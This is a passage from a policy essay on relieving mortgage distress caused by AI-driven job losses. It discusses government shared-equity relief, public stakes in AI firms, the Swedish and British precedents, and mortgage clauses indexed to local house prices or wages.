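Renters are more likely to accept relief if the public shares in any later gain. Suppose the government pays the reference household's top-ups for five years, which costs $74,000, in exchange for half of any rise in the value of its house. If the price recovered from $350,000 to $500,000, the government would get $75,000 back, and the family would keep about $23,000 after selling. If the price never recovered, taxpayers would get nothing back. Having to share the gain could also put borrowers off, as Britain found when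 it turned its mortgage interest benefit into a loan and most claimants dropped out.

The same principle applies to banks and AI companies. Sweden's government kept the bank shares it acquired and had the main opposition party's support, but it lost the next election, in 1994. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) reported that US policymakers were exploring government stakes in AI firms. CSAIP found that such ownership schemes had less support than training and other help for workers, perhaps because they are less familiar.

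Mian and colleagues doubt that politicians can agree on debt relief once a crisis has polarised them, so they suggest writing it into mortgages in advance. A contract could cut the debt automatically if local house prices fell far enough. No borrower can move a whole city's prices, so nobody could qualify by missing payments. After a 30% fall, the reference household would pay $1,679 a month, which is still 45% of its new income, so a clause linked to local wages might suit an AI shock better. Lenders would charge for either clause, because they would lose money on every loan in the city, including those of borrowers who still had their jobs.

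Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence*, published in November 2026, argues that uncertainty about the scale of job losses is no excuse for delaying help. But politicians have little to gain from acting early. In 2008, Republicans responded to mortgage defaults that had already happened in their districts, whereas by late 2026 AI had not caused a wave of defaults.
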